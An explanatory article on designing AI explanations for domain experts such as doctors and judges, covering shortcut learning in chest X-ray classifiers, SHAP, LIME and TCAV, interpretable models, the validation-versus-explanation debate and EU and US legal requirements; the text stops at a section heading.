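# Designing AI explanations for domain experts such as doctors and judges

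## Explanations of AI models and the people who use them

Explainable AI is the area of machine learning research that studies how to explain to people why a model produced an output, or how the model behaves in general. Researchers made many of the best-known tools to inspect their own models. These tools often produce a ranked list of inputs or a coloured overlay on a picture, which suits readers who know how such models work. Doctors, judges and social workers now also receive advice from models. Most of them have never trained a model but know far more than an engineer about the decisions they make, so explanations for them have to assume different knowledge.

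### One scan, two sets of questions

A radiologist reads a chest X-ray alongside a model's output of "pneumothorax, probability 0.91". A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The engineer who maintains the model would ask how well it separates diseased from healthy films that were not used in its training. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly picked diseased film above a randomly picked healthy one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The radiologist would ask where the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall, and whether the model would have given the same answer yesterday, before the drain visible on today's film was put in.

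*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier built on a public collection of 112,120 chest films. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist then reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. When the team scored the two groups separately, the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mainly described patients who had already been diagnosed and treated, while the classifier did worse on the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

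The problem persists in newer models. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) covers large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. On small pneumothoraces without a tube, none of them did better than guessing until the researchers fine-tuned them, or trained them further on that task.

Clinicians who know hospital routine can sometimes suspect that a classifier relies on a misleading feature without needing an explanation method. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a clinician warned an AI coding agent that patients usually get drains after the diagnosis. The agent trained a drain detector, used it to label the films, and rebuilt the classifier to depend less on drains. The partial correlation between the classifier's output and the presence of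 a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07.

### What a trained model contains

A trained model is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights. In training, a computer runs the formula on examples with known answers and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to those answers. Each input is called a feature. In a patient record, the features might be age, blood pressure and sodium level. In an image, they are pixel values. A wrist-fracture detector from the same work by Zhao and colleagues takes images of 640 by 896 pixels, which makes more than 570,000 features per image.

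When a model uses only a few features, its formula can be easy to read. If a risk score is 0.03 × age − 0.02 × blood pressure plus a constant, a doctor can work out that ten more years of age add 0.3 to the score. A neural network is much harder to read because it computes a probability through dozens of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple fixed function (such as replacing negative sums with zero) and passes the result on.

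A value of 1.37 in a unit in the middle of a neural network is exact but useless to a reader. It combines contributions from thousands of pixels, and training corrects only the final output, so nothing in the procedure makes a unit correspond to a lung edge, a rib or any other named feature. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of qualitative studies, quotes a researcher who described AI diagnosis as "not based on anatomical features".

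Another researcher there replied that clinicians are "black boxes too". That is partly fair, but a radiologist who cannot reconstruct her own reasoning can still point to the relevant features in an image. When Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked 46 radiologists and trainees how they explain a diagnosis to colleagues, 44 named important imaging features (*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*).

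### The main kinds of explanation

Explanation methods are meant to turn a model's numbers into something a person can use. The invented examples below all concern the patient with the suspected pneumothorax.

- A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output: "low oxygen saturation +0.21, age +0.04".
- A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for an image, in the form of highlighted pixels or regions: a red patch over the top of the left lung.
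- A *rule* states conditions under which the model's output stays the same, or nearly always does: "if oxygen saturation is below 90% and heart rate above 120, the output is 'high risk'".
- An *example-based explanation* shows similar or typical cases from the data: three earlier films close to this one, with their diagnoses.
- A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output: "without the drain, the output would have been 'no pneumothorax'".
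- A *concept-based explanation* ties the output to a property that experts have a name for, such as "visible lung edge", although the model receives only pixels.
- *Written reasons* are ordinary sentences: "A thin line runs parallel to the chest wall, with no lung markings beyond it."

Most of the common methods that *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) lists are feature attributions, and two of these come up very often. One is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which makes many altered copies of a case, for example with patches of the film greyed out, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original, and presents the weights of that sum as the explanation.

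SHAP, or Shapley Additive exPlanations, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a model's average output is a risk of 0.20. Adding this patient's blood pressure alone moves the risk to 0.30, adding the oxygen saturation alone moves it to 0.50, and the two together bring it to 0.70. Blood pressure therefore contributes 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, an average of 0.15. Oxygen saturation contributes 0.30 or 0.40, an average of 0.35. These averages are the Shapley values, and they always add up:

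f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the output for this patient, φ₀ is the average output, and φ₁ to φₙ are the contributions of the n features. The number of possible orders grows so fast with n that software normally has to estimate the values. A data scientist in finance interviewed for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) called LIME "highly volatile" because a different random seed gave very different results. The same person found SHAP more consistent but doubted that consistency was good enough.

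Doctors may want information about the patient rather than an explanation of the model. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) followed the design of a system for a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich. The system predicts delayed cerebral ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the brain that can follow a haemorrhage. The developers wanted clinicians to understand the model, so they displayed Shapley values for each laboratory result over time. One attending physician replied, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The physician wanted to know what the team had done on the day the risk peaked, whether the patient had developed the condition, and whether Mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull, would reduce the risk. Only four of the 112 people in the study were developers,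 all at one hospital, so the study offers limited evidence about what developers want.

The Mannitol question is a request for a counterfactual, and the answer can mislead. A user who changes a value in the record and sees the score fall learns how the output depends on that input, but not whether treatment would protect the patient, because the developers had trained this model only on correlations. Bienefeld and colleagues give the example of a kidney marker. Lowering its value on the screen could lower the risk score and mislead a clinician into thinking that the real risk had fallen too.

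### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods, which developers apply after training to models that were not designed to be interpretable. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, contrasts post-hoc methods with models that are interpretable by design. It also separates local methods, which explain a single prediction, from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour over a dataset.

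Decision trees, short lists of rules and simple weighted sums are the standard readable models. *Transparent AI* (2025) advises developers to prefer such models wherever performance allows, on the grounds that they represent the decision process more accurately than a post-hoc account. Hong and colleagues point out that these models lose their advantage as they grow. A tree with thousands of branches can still be inspected, but it is too large for anyone to understand.

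Some models are compromises between a short rule list and an opaque network. The wrist-fracture detector came from a clinician's request for a model in which the regions that drive the prediction also mark the fracture. The coding agent built a network that computes a map of fracture evidence across the X-ray and uses that map both to predict whether there is a fracture and to locate it. In 96.3% of the fractures that Zhao and colleagues evaluated, the highest point of the map fell inside the annotated fracture region. Only the map is readable, however. An ordinary neural network computes it, so a doctor can see where the evidence lies but has to guess what about that spot counted as evidence.

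### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to the person reading it. An explanation can be one without the other. Suppose a model detects a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray by recognizing the drain used to treat it. A saliency map that highlights the drain is faithful, but a radiologist will find it absurd. A map that highlights the edge of the lung will look right to the radiologist but misrepresent what drove the output.

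Ketabi and colleagues propose separate tests for fidelity and for what they call alignment with clinical evidence. To test alignment, a researcher measures how much the highlighted area overlaps with the area a radiologist has outlined by hand. To test fidelity, the researcher alters the highlighted feature and checks whether the model's performance changes much. High overlap cannot replace the fidelity test, and it should arouse suspicion if the classifier depends on drains.

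Their guidelines also suggest adjusting a model in training so that its attention maps overlap more with radiologists' outlines. This is sound advice when the prediction depends on the attention map, as in the fracture detector. In other models, it may make the map look better without reducing the model's reliance on drains. Ketabi and colleagues themselves acknowledge that it is unsettled how much attention maps reveal about a model's decisions.

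A plausible explanation of a wrong answer can do harm. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations create unwarranted trust, leading users to believe that a system will serve them well even when its advice is incorrect. Yet plausibility is what experts are able to check. The clinicians in Zurich could accept an output that agreed with established knowledge without understanding how the model had reached it. When the display linked a high white blood cell count to the risk, a resident who knew of no such link wondered whether it was a random correlation. That doubt is useful for judging the model only if the display is faithful to the model. Otherwise, the resident may mistake a fault in the explanation for a fault in the model.

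### Who interprets a model, and what they know

A domain expert is someone trained in the field where a model is used, such as medicine or law, but not in machine learning. This distinction is less clear in practice. About half of Ketabi and colleagues' respondents had no significant experience with machine learning, but a few had applied it in research or practice.

Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies about who takes part in interpreting models, and found three roles. Model builders design and test the models. Model breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, know enough to identify where a model goes wrong. Model consumers, such as physicians and loan officers, act on the output. One person can hold several roles. For example, an interviewee with the job title of medical doctor did data science work and described feedback meetings about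 every three weeks.

The work of explaining a model starts before the model exists, when its builders ask business analysts which variables should matter, and continues after launch. It consists largely of conversation. A data scientist in healthcare recalled a doctor who always looked at the same five things and had no use for a ranking of 200 features. However, 17 of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers, so the study's evidence about what doctors want is mostly second-hand.

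Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that roles, which describe what people do in a project, are a poor guide to what they know, since "consumer" covers both doctors and patients. They also object to dividing people into experts and lay people, or placing them on a scale from novice to expert, because these measures typically capture knowledge of machine learning and miss what a person has learned elsewhere.

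The framework divides knowledge into three contexts: machine learning, the field that the data come from, and the milieu, meaning the physical setting and surrounding society. Within each context, a person may have formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. The table applies the three contexts to a radiologist, a hospital data scientist, and a judge who has a defendant's risk score.

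| Person | Machine learning | Field of the data | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | No formal training | Case law and precedent; memories of past defendants | The courthouse; how heavily police patrol each district |
| Radiologist | Perhaps a short course | Anatomy and disease; long practice with imaging software | When drains go in; how little time a night shift allows |
| Hospital data scientist | Formal training and tricks of the trade | Codes and gaps in the records; little bedside experience | Which wards fill in which fields |

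Of a data scientist, a radiologist and a judge, only the data scientist is an expert in machine learning. Yet the radiologist is the one likely to recognise that a drain in an image is a consequence of the diagnosis, and the judge may be the only one who can say that a count of past arrests partly reflects where the police were. An explanation in terms of the model's components would not use either piece of knowledge.

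Suresh and colleagues checked the framework against 58 papers on interpretability and found every combination of knowledge and context in more than one paper. However, 23 papers dealt with people who had instrumental knowledge of machine learning, and only four with people who had formal knowledge of the milieu. The framework describes readers but does not prescribe an explanation for each, and Suresh and colleagues call its benefits for study design speculative.

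Later work has only partly adopted the distinction between domain knowledge and AI knowledge. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) treats knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI as separate. But Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, still sort users by their competence in AI, with domain experts at the low end.

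Differences within a single profession make any such sorting harder. Suresh and colleagues suggest that residents or medical students could stand in for doctors who are hard to recruit for a study, because they share the formal knowledge of medicine. But that shared knowledge may not make them good substitutes. In the radiology survey, Ketabi and colleagues asked what makes a model explainable, and 86% of the senior radiologists but none of the residents chose standardised scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS categories for breast images. Both groups had studied the same medicine, though they were small, with about fourteen seniors and twenty residents.

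## The case for explaining a model in the expert's own terms

The argument for describing a model to doctors and judges in the vocabulary of medicine and law has four premises:

1. Doctors and judges, not engineers, make the decision and answer for it.
2. Doctors and judges know things that can expose a model's error.
3. They can apply that knowledge only if someone states the model's behaviour in terms they use.
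4. The tools that engineers made for themselves do not state it in those terms.

If all four hold, whoever supplies a model to a hospital or court should also describe its behaviour in terms doctors or judges use, such as lung edges or previous convictions, and keep descriptions of pixels and network units for engineers. Some critics think validated accuracy makes such a description unnecessary. Others would rather replace an opaque model than describe it.

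### Fused glands and a bluish tint

Been Kim, then a research scientist at Google Brain, argued for explaining models in the expert's own terms in a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. Her example is a doctor who uses a model to diagnose cancer from images of cell specimens. Doctors examining the specimens themselves might look for "fused glands", and they would also consider the patient's age and any earlier chemotherapy. If the model's output depends on the same things, the doctor has some reason to believe that it is not based on a random correlation.

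Kim also describes the opposite case, in which the doctors notice that the model predicts cancer for many images with a bluish artefact, which they think should not affect the prediction. If a test then shows that "blue" strongly affects the output, they have found a fault. An engineer could measure the same dependence and see nothing wrong, because image classifiers often use colour.

Kim says that Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, considered neural networks highly interpretable because anyone can look up the value of every node. She replies that people describe a dog by saying it has puffy hair, not by giving the colour values of pixels 100 to 200. Her group's method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), therefore measures how much a concept the user chooses affects the model's output. Kim found that experts in Google's medical projects often had a list of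 such concepts ready. One doctor who treats diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, already had many hypotheses about what the model was doing.

Kim wants doctors to understand a model "just enough to safely use the tool", not in full. She compares a model to a chainsaw, whose owner needs to know the warnings in the manual but not the engineering. This comparison understates the risk, because the maker of a chainsaw knows its dangers and can list them, whereas a diagnostic model may have faults that nobody has found. A doctor's list of concepts will reveal only the faults that the doctor thinks to test for. Kim's case against making trust the aim is stronger. She argues that people are easily fooled into trusting something, so an explanation should help them find out when a system is unsafe.

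### Validated accuracy as a substitute

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current explainability methods can support decisions about individual patients. They want hospitals to rely on rigorous validation across many populations. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View, which holds that a clinician may use a system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and devices. The rival Explanation View also requires the clinician to have a post-hoc explanation of why the model produced that output.

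Supporters of validation over explanation often point out that doctors prescribe lithium, metformin and paracetamol because experience and trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. One side follows Alex John London, who ranks accuracy above explanation, and the other follows Luciano Floridi, who would add explicability to the four established principles of medical ethics.

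London's argument is partly a warning about expert knowledge. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, and trials eventually proved them wrong. A doctor who rejects a model's output because it conflicts with accepted theory may be repeating that mistake. The second premise is that expert knowledge can expose a model's errors, but that knowledge can also lead an expert to see an error where there is none.

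Several of the reviewed publications point out a weakness in the comparison with drugs. Doctors can usually expect a drug to work outside the trial that tested it, but a model may be less accurate at another hospital in the same city. One model for diabetic retinopathy outperformed specialists during development, then could not grade many of the photographs from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the data and the testing, and that a clinician can anticipate them by checking whether the patient resembles the people in the training data. They are probably right about the Thai hospital, where staff needed to know what kind of photograph the model could handle and would not have learned this sooner from an explanation of an individual output.

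Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that a hospital can ask for both validation and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and developers who can see that a model relies on something clinically implausible can discard it before a trial starts. They also find drugs a poor comparison for complex models, which may be more like radiography machines. Only trained specialists may operate those machines, because they can fail in ways that somebody has to control. How much explanation a tool needs would then depend on its use. Software that speeds up image reconstruction might need none, while a model that predicts complications might need some if doctors have to assess the reasons for the predicted risk.

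Ghassemi and colleagues' further objection concerns individual patients. A heat map can show that a region of the lung mattered without showing what about it mattered, and clinicians tend to assume that the model noticed what they would have noticed. Cinà and colleagues accept this objection for images but not for patient records, where "glucose" or "body mass index" already means something to a doctor. Their reply narrows the objection considerably but does not remove it, because a number next to a familiar name may still misrepresent the model.

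The chest-drain classifier gives some support to each side. Its overall score would have passed an ordinary validation. Luke Oakden-Rayner, who co-wrote *The false hope*, led the team that found the fault. The team did not need an explanation method, only a review of the missed cases and separate scores for the two groups of films. More thorough validation can therefore do much of what people hope to get from explanations. But only someone who knew when patients receive drains would have thought to divide the films that way. The second premise still holds because the validation itself depended on a domain expert, although the expert contributed during testing and not at the bedside.

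Even when a model is accurate, the doctor still has to make a decision. Holm points out that choosing a treatment requires judgments of value as well as predictions. A patient may refuse the option with the best statistics because it would end an activity she cares about or because her religion forbids it, and a validation study cannot determine whether she should.

### How experts come to notice an error

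The drain case also shows that the third premise is too strong if it refers only to explanations of single outputs. The radiologists learned that the classifier did much worse on films without a drain, which describes its general behaviour in words every radiologist uses, but they never learned why it gave a particular film its score. The premise is easier to defend if a table of error rates for familiar groups of patients counts as a statement in the expert's terms.

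A readable model can serve the same purpose. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, helped New York City's power company predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. In a 2023 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, she recalls giving the company a model that used the number of neutral cables. The staff told her at once that this variable did not belong there, and they were right, because the database had a flaw. They could object because the variable had a name they used at work.

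Sometimes an expert correctly spots something odd in a model, but what follows from it is open to dispute. Blackman and Veerapen discuss a model that treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia. Patients with asthma did do better in the data, because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. Many writers use the case to show why doctors need to see a model's reasons. London replies that the model may have been right about the risk of death under normal care, and wrong only as a guide to who needs that care. A doctor would need to know that asthma lowered the risk score and what the score was supposed to predict.

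The fourth premise, that engineers' tools do not use the expert's terms, is only partly true. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. A saliency map that highlighted the word would have needed no translation. Such a map is much less useful when the highlighted region could matter for several reasons. In another of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so the map shows which part of the image the network used but not how that part supported either label.

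### Rudin's case for replacing opaque models

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would build models that people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main argument is that a post-hoc explanation can't match the model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation in place of the model. When an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, readers can't tell which cases are in the other 10%.

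An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple linear model that included race, and concluded that the score depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. If so, telling a judge that a defendant had a high score "because they are black" might fairly summarise the pattern of scores but would misdescribe how COMPAS calculated them.

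Holm answers the claim that an approximation cannot explain anything by pointing out that scientists explain gases with the ideal gas law, which is not exactly true of any gas. This is a good answer, but physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, while a doctor looking at LIME weights has no similar guide to when they are wrong. Holm acknowledges that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of validated scientific models.

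Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age. Her example is CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

(misclassified cases ÷ n) + λ × (number of rules)

where n is the number of training cases and λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. For data from Broward County, Florida, it found a list of three rules in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Everyone else gets the prediction "no arrest".

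The list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. Rudin points out that if each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one mistake on a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A judge can also see from the list's three rules that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

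COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, which makes it weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. It is harder to build a readable model for images, but her group has built neural networks for mammograms that compare parts of a new image with parts of earlier ones. She reports no loss of accuracy, though such models take more work to train.

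Blackman and Veerapen use a mathematical argument to defend the idea that explainability has a cost. Let A be the set of all possible models for a task and E the subset that people can understand. The best model in E can never beat the best model in A:

max(E) ≤ max(A)

This is true, but it allows for equal accuracy, and it applies to the best possible model, not the one a team will find with its own data and budget. In the New York project, different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the results and correcting the data led to significant improvements. The argument also doesn't apply to post-hoc methods, which can't lower a model's accuracy because they leave the model unchanged.

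Kim objects to Rudin's position on practical grounds. Organisations already use opaque models for important purposes, Google has many of them, and anyone who offers to replace them all is unlikely to succeed. Medicine was in the same position by 2023, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised at least 581 AI models involved in medical decisions, many of them opaque, according to Quanta Magazine's introduction to Rudin's interview. A hospital that buys such a model cannot rebuild it. This is a good reason to explain existing models, but not to build another opaque one where a readable model would do as well.

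Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a new opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. She concedes that the stricter rule could discourage companies from doing useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

Rudin objects to post-hoc methods, not to the expert's vocabulary. She holds that interpretability differs by field and that defining it requires domain expertise, so a short formula whose variables a judge doesn't know would not meet her standard. Readability may also have a drawback. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes an experiment, cited by Ghassemi, in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see how the model weighted its inputs.

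### The duty to give reasons

Some decisions require reasons even when they are correct. Courts in many countries must give reasons for a judgment so that the losing party can challenge them and a higher court can review them. One publication in Blackman and Veerapen's review connects this duty to the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy in Articles 6 and 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It argues that people can hardly contest an automated decision if they cannot find out how the system reached it.

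The duty applies to the judge's decision, however, and not directly to the model. A judge could write a careful judgment based on the charge and the defendant's record without mentioning a risk score that had influenced the sentence. The reasons would look complete, and the defendant would have no chance to dispute the score. If the judge mentions the score but says only that it was high, an appeal court has very little to examine. The court would at least need to know what the score counts and what it leaves out.

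Holm makes a similar argument about clinicians, who have to justify the evidence they present to a patient. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. It lists the expected side effects but cannot show why this treatment should work better than the others. The doctor can tell the patient that the system is accurate, but they have little to discuss. Holm limits the claim to decisions that doctor and patient are supposed to make together, and accepts that a clinician may sometimes defer to a validated system.

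Blackman and Veerapen think that requiring explanations of AI models holds them to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. They cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients never receive a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. Doctors weigh these recommendations against everything else they know, and could treat an opaque model's output the same way. Blackman and Veerapen find the popular comparison with MRI scanners less convincing, because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics.

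General knowledge of a field is often enough to recognise a bad reason. A doctor with no other evidence about a specimen still knows that a bluish tint is not a sign of cancer, and can reject an output that depends on it. This casts doubt on the claim that clinicians with no other evidence about a treatment cannot assess an explanation and must rely on the system's test results anyway. That claim is half of an argument against requiring explanations. The other half is that an explanation may help clinicians who do have other evidence, but is not essential.

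Blackman and Veerapen conclude that none of the arguments makes explainability necessary as long as a clinician takes part in the decision. But they find that fair procedure and fundamental rights weigh heavily against opaque systems that decide on their own. Their conclusion is compatible with the four premises, which support explanations as a useful check but do not imply that care without them is unethical.

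### What European and American law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including some in the administration of justice, and Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployers, such as a hospital or a court, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's characteristics, including its purpose, accuracy and known risks. A description of features that help explain an output is required only "where applicable", so a provider can comply by giving information about the model without explaining each output.

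Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, but does not require an explanation of the model. It still comes closest to the argument from expert knowledge, because a judge who cannot tell what a score leaves out hardly understands the system's limitations.

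Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask the deployer of an Annex III system to explain a decision based on it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must explain the part that the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken", but need not describe the model's calculation. Rudin complained that earlier European data protection law left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. Article 86 requires it to be "clear and meaningful", which leaves that question open.

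The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act but not Article 86. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III, which includes the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which includes medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

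Medical devices may face lighter requirements under the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes a new provision that allows limits on Articles 13 and 14, among others, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those limits.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then. It also does little for patients, because it does not cover medical devices that fall only under Annex I.

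The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. In guidance finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026, the FDA advises developers to describe the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing in plain language. The review condition goes further than Article 13, because the clinician must be able to examine the grounds for a particular recommendation. But it does not require a faithful account of the model's internal calculation, and developers who cannot meet it may still seek authorisation for their software as a device. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, so a pneumothorax classifier would be a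 device however well its makers explained it.

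## Asking a trained model about an expert's concept

A doctor who wants to know whether a cancer model relies on fused glands can test this with TCAV, a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) present in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The doctor supplies example images of the concept, and software estimates how the model's output would change if its internal values moved towards those of the examples. This works without retraining the model, even if nobody thought of the concept before training.

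### From example images to a score

Suppose an eye doctor wants to know whether a model that grades photographs of the retina uses microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The analysis runs as follows:

1. The doctor collects photographs that show microaneurysms. A set of random photographs serves as the comparison. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 images.
2. The computer runs both sets through the network and records the activations, meaning the values of the units, in one chosen layer. If the layer has 1,000 units, each photograph becomes a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions.
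3. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of points.
4. The vector v, which has length 1, is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the doctor's examples. This is the concept activation vector, and it stands for "more like a microaneurysm" in that layer.
5. For every image x in the class of interest, such as "mild disease", the computer works out a sensitivity:

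S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

6. The TCAV score is the share of those images with S above 0.

In the formula, f(x) is the list of activations for the image, and h turns those activations into the network's output for the class. The gradient ∇h lists how fast that output rises as each activation increases. Multiplying the gradient by v, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the rate at which the output rises as the activations move in the concept's direction.

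Here is an invented case with two units, four images and v = (0.6, 0.8):

| Image | Gradient | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44 |
| 3 | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.3 + 0.08 = 0.38 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75.

The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. If the third sensitivity were −20 instead of −0.2, the score would still be 0.75, although the average sensitivity would fall from about 0.2 to −4.7. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean that the concept accounts for 75% of the output, nor does it mean that the concept appears in 75% of the images. A score of 0.25 would mean that a concept's effect on most images is negative, not that the concept is a third as important as this one.

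Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector and a score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the analysis with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect. In one layer of a network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Passing shows that an effect is consistent but not that it is large, since with hundreds of runs an average of 0.52 could pass.

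According to *FastCAV* (2025), the network has not learned the concept well if the linear classifier in step 3 separates the doctor's examples from the random photographs poorly. High classifier accuracy shows only that the layer contains information about the concept, and the output may not depend on that information.

### How the method did in its first tests

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on two widely used image classifiers. Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", an association nobody had intended to teach the network.

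To test TCAV against a known answer, the team built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each picture. They trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that still classified these well must have relied on the object rather than the caption. The TCAV scores agreed with the results of this test. For cabs, the object mattered more than the caption in every network, and for cucumbers, the object's score rose as the captions in training became less reliable.

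Fifty online workers tried to reach the same answer from saliency maps. In each task, a worker looked at four images with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. The workers picked the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

That result is evidence against the two kinds of saliency map in the test. It is much weaker evidence about whether TCAV helps people, because the workers never saw any TCAV results. The comparison is between a number that software computed and a picture that people had to interpret. The workers were also not experts, and recognising a cab takes no training, so a radiologist might read a saliency map of a chest X-ray better or worse than they read theirs.

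In its medical case, the team studied a model that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). At level 4, the concepts that doctors associate with that stage had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. At level 1 (mild disease), a type of aneurysm more common at level 2 also had a high score. The doctor who reviewed the results saw this as a possible reason the model often graded mild disease as moderate. She said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1.

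Her explanation fits the model's errors, so it is more convincing than a doctor's objection to an output that might have been correct. To confirm it, the team would have had to retrain the model to rely less on the sign. She could not use TCAV to correct the model herself, and she was the only doctor the team consulted.

### Which images the expert chooses

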